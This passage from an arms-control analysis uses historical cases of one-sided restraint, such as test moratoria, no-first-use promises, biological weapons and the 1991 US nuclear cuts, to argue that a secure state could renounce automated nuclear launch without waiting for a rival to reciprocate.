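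Biological weapons are the closest match among the three main cases, because much of the work looks the same whether it is for defence or attack. Christopher Park, also writing in the annex, proposes that states share their military doctrine and training, since large-scale use of biological weapons would require trained troops. Such sharing would help less with a dead hand, which is meant to work without most of the people who would need training.

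A promise never to use nuclear weapons first is another close parallel, because it also concerns a future decision that nobody can inspect. The Soviet Union made this promise in 1982. Western governments mostly dismissed it, and Warsaw Pact documents that came to light after the Cold War described plans for early nuclear use. Russia dropped the promise in 1993. China has made the same promise since 1964, and neither the United States nor Russia has a matching policy today. China's long practice of storing warheads apart from missiles made its promise more believable.

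### What a handful of cases can show

Bidgood and Revill say their findings apply only so far because they rest on three American and Soviet cases. All three cases are famous, and all led to something people now see as progress. The sample leaves out concessions that rivals ignored and people forgot, so it probably makes restraint look more effective than it is.

Critics of restraint can also pick cases, such as President Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber in 1977. He asked for nothing in return, and the Soviet build-up continued. His defence secretary, Harold Brown, later said of the Soviets that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". But Carter cancelled the bomber partly because he expected cruise missiles to do its job better, so Soviet leaders had little reason to see the cancellation as restraint.

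The cases also provide little evidence about rivals other than Washington and Moscow. India and Pakistan have not tested nuclear weapons since 1998, despite repeated crises and without a treaty. Rabia Akhtar cites this example to argue that one-sided steps can make a rivalry more predictable without ever leading to an agreement. However, both stopped at about the same time and under heavy international pressure, so neither was clearly answering the other.

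It is also hard to tell whether one side's restraint causes the other's, because the conditions that lead a government to offer restraint, such as better relations or a shortage of money, can also lead its rival to do the same. The Soviet Union might have cut its tactical weapons in the early 1990s without Bush's speech, though probably more slowly. No country has publicly renounced automated launch in a binding way, so there is no direct evidence on how rivals would respond.

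### Restraint that pays without an answer

The historical cases are more helpful on how long restraint lasts than on whether rivals will answer it.

| Initiative | What the state gained without a response | Main rivals' response | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | An end to a programme of little military use | Signed a treaty, then secretly broke it | Still US policy |
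| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985 | A better public image | None in kind at the time | About 19 months |
| US nuclear cuts, 1991 | Lower costs and fewer weapons to guard | Similar cuts, never verified | Mostly still in place |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | Little, unless NATO also held back | None | About six and a half years |
| US pledge on anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Less debris around its own satellites | Russia, China and India did not join | Still in place in early 2025 |

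The promises that lasted longest were useful to the state that made them even if no other state followed. The Soviet test moratorium and the Russian missile moratorium depended on a response, and both ended when none came. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and even useful restraint can weaken. The United States is now developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would reverse part of what Bush did in 1991.

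South Africa is an extreme example of restraint that did not depend on a response from rivals. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990 and disclosed this only in 1993. Its leaders no longer thought they needed the weapons, and they could hardly have been hoping for a response to a step they had kept secret.

A secure state would likewise benefit from renouncing automated launch even if Russia signed a matching promise and then broke it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

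Limits on other weapons might win over a vulnerable rival, but unlike renouncing automated launch, they could weaken the secure state if the rival did not reciprocate. The secure state could therefore renounce automated launch unconditionally and offer the other limits in small steps, as Osgood proposed, with each new step depending on how the rival had responded to the last.
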